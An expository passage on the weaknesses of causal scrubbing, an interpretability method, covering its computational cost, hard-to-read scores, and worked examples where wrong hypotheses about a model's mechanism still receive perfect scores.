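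Causal scrubbing requires a detailed hypothesis and a lot of computation. In the parentheses model, one calculation for the most detailed hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs. The scores are also hard to interpret. They can fall below zero or exceed 100%, and according to the appendix they are not very meaningful as fractions. One of the method's developers later wrote that it is "moderately annoying to implement" and tends to make explanations look bad, which the developer thought they deserved.

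A perfect score does not identify the mechanism either. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs with known steps. One program took two digits and returned true or false after several steps. A hypothesis that replaced those steps with a single different calculation that always gave the same answer had a scrubbed loss of 0, as did the correct description. For the same reason, a hypothesis that part of a model sorts a list does not determine which sorting algorithm that part uses.

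Adding intermediate steps to the hypothesis can help. In another test, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. Every order gives the same total, but most give different subtotals from the program's. Scrubbing produced a higher loss for hypotheses with the wrong subtotals, but could not distinguish orders that differed only in a swap of the first two digits. However, the researcher has to match each extra step to a part of the model.

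Scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that predicts different outputs from the model's. Suppose the correct answer is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, but the model always returns the first bit. It is then right on two of the four inputs and wrong on the other two. To test the false hypothesis that the model returns the second bit, scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random. The model is now right half the time on every input, so its average loss is unchanged and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Comparing the losses input by input exposes the error. This needs no new kind of intervention, but it does need several random draws for each input.

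Comparing two hypotheses on test data doesn't help if the data can't distinguish them. If the signals *a* and *b* equal 1 on every input, scrubbing replaces each 1 with another 1, so the hypothesis that the model adds the signals and the hypothesis that it multiplies them both pass. The researcher has to find inputs on which the signals vary, or set both signals to zero and measure how far the output falls.
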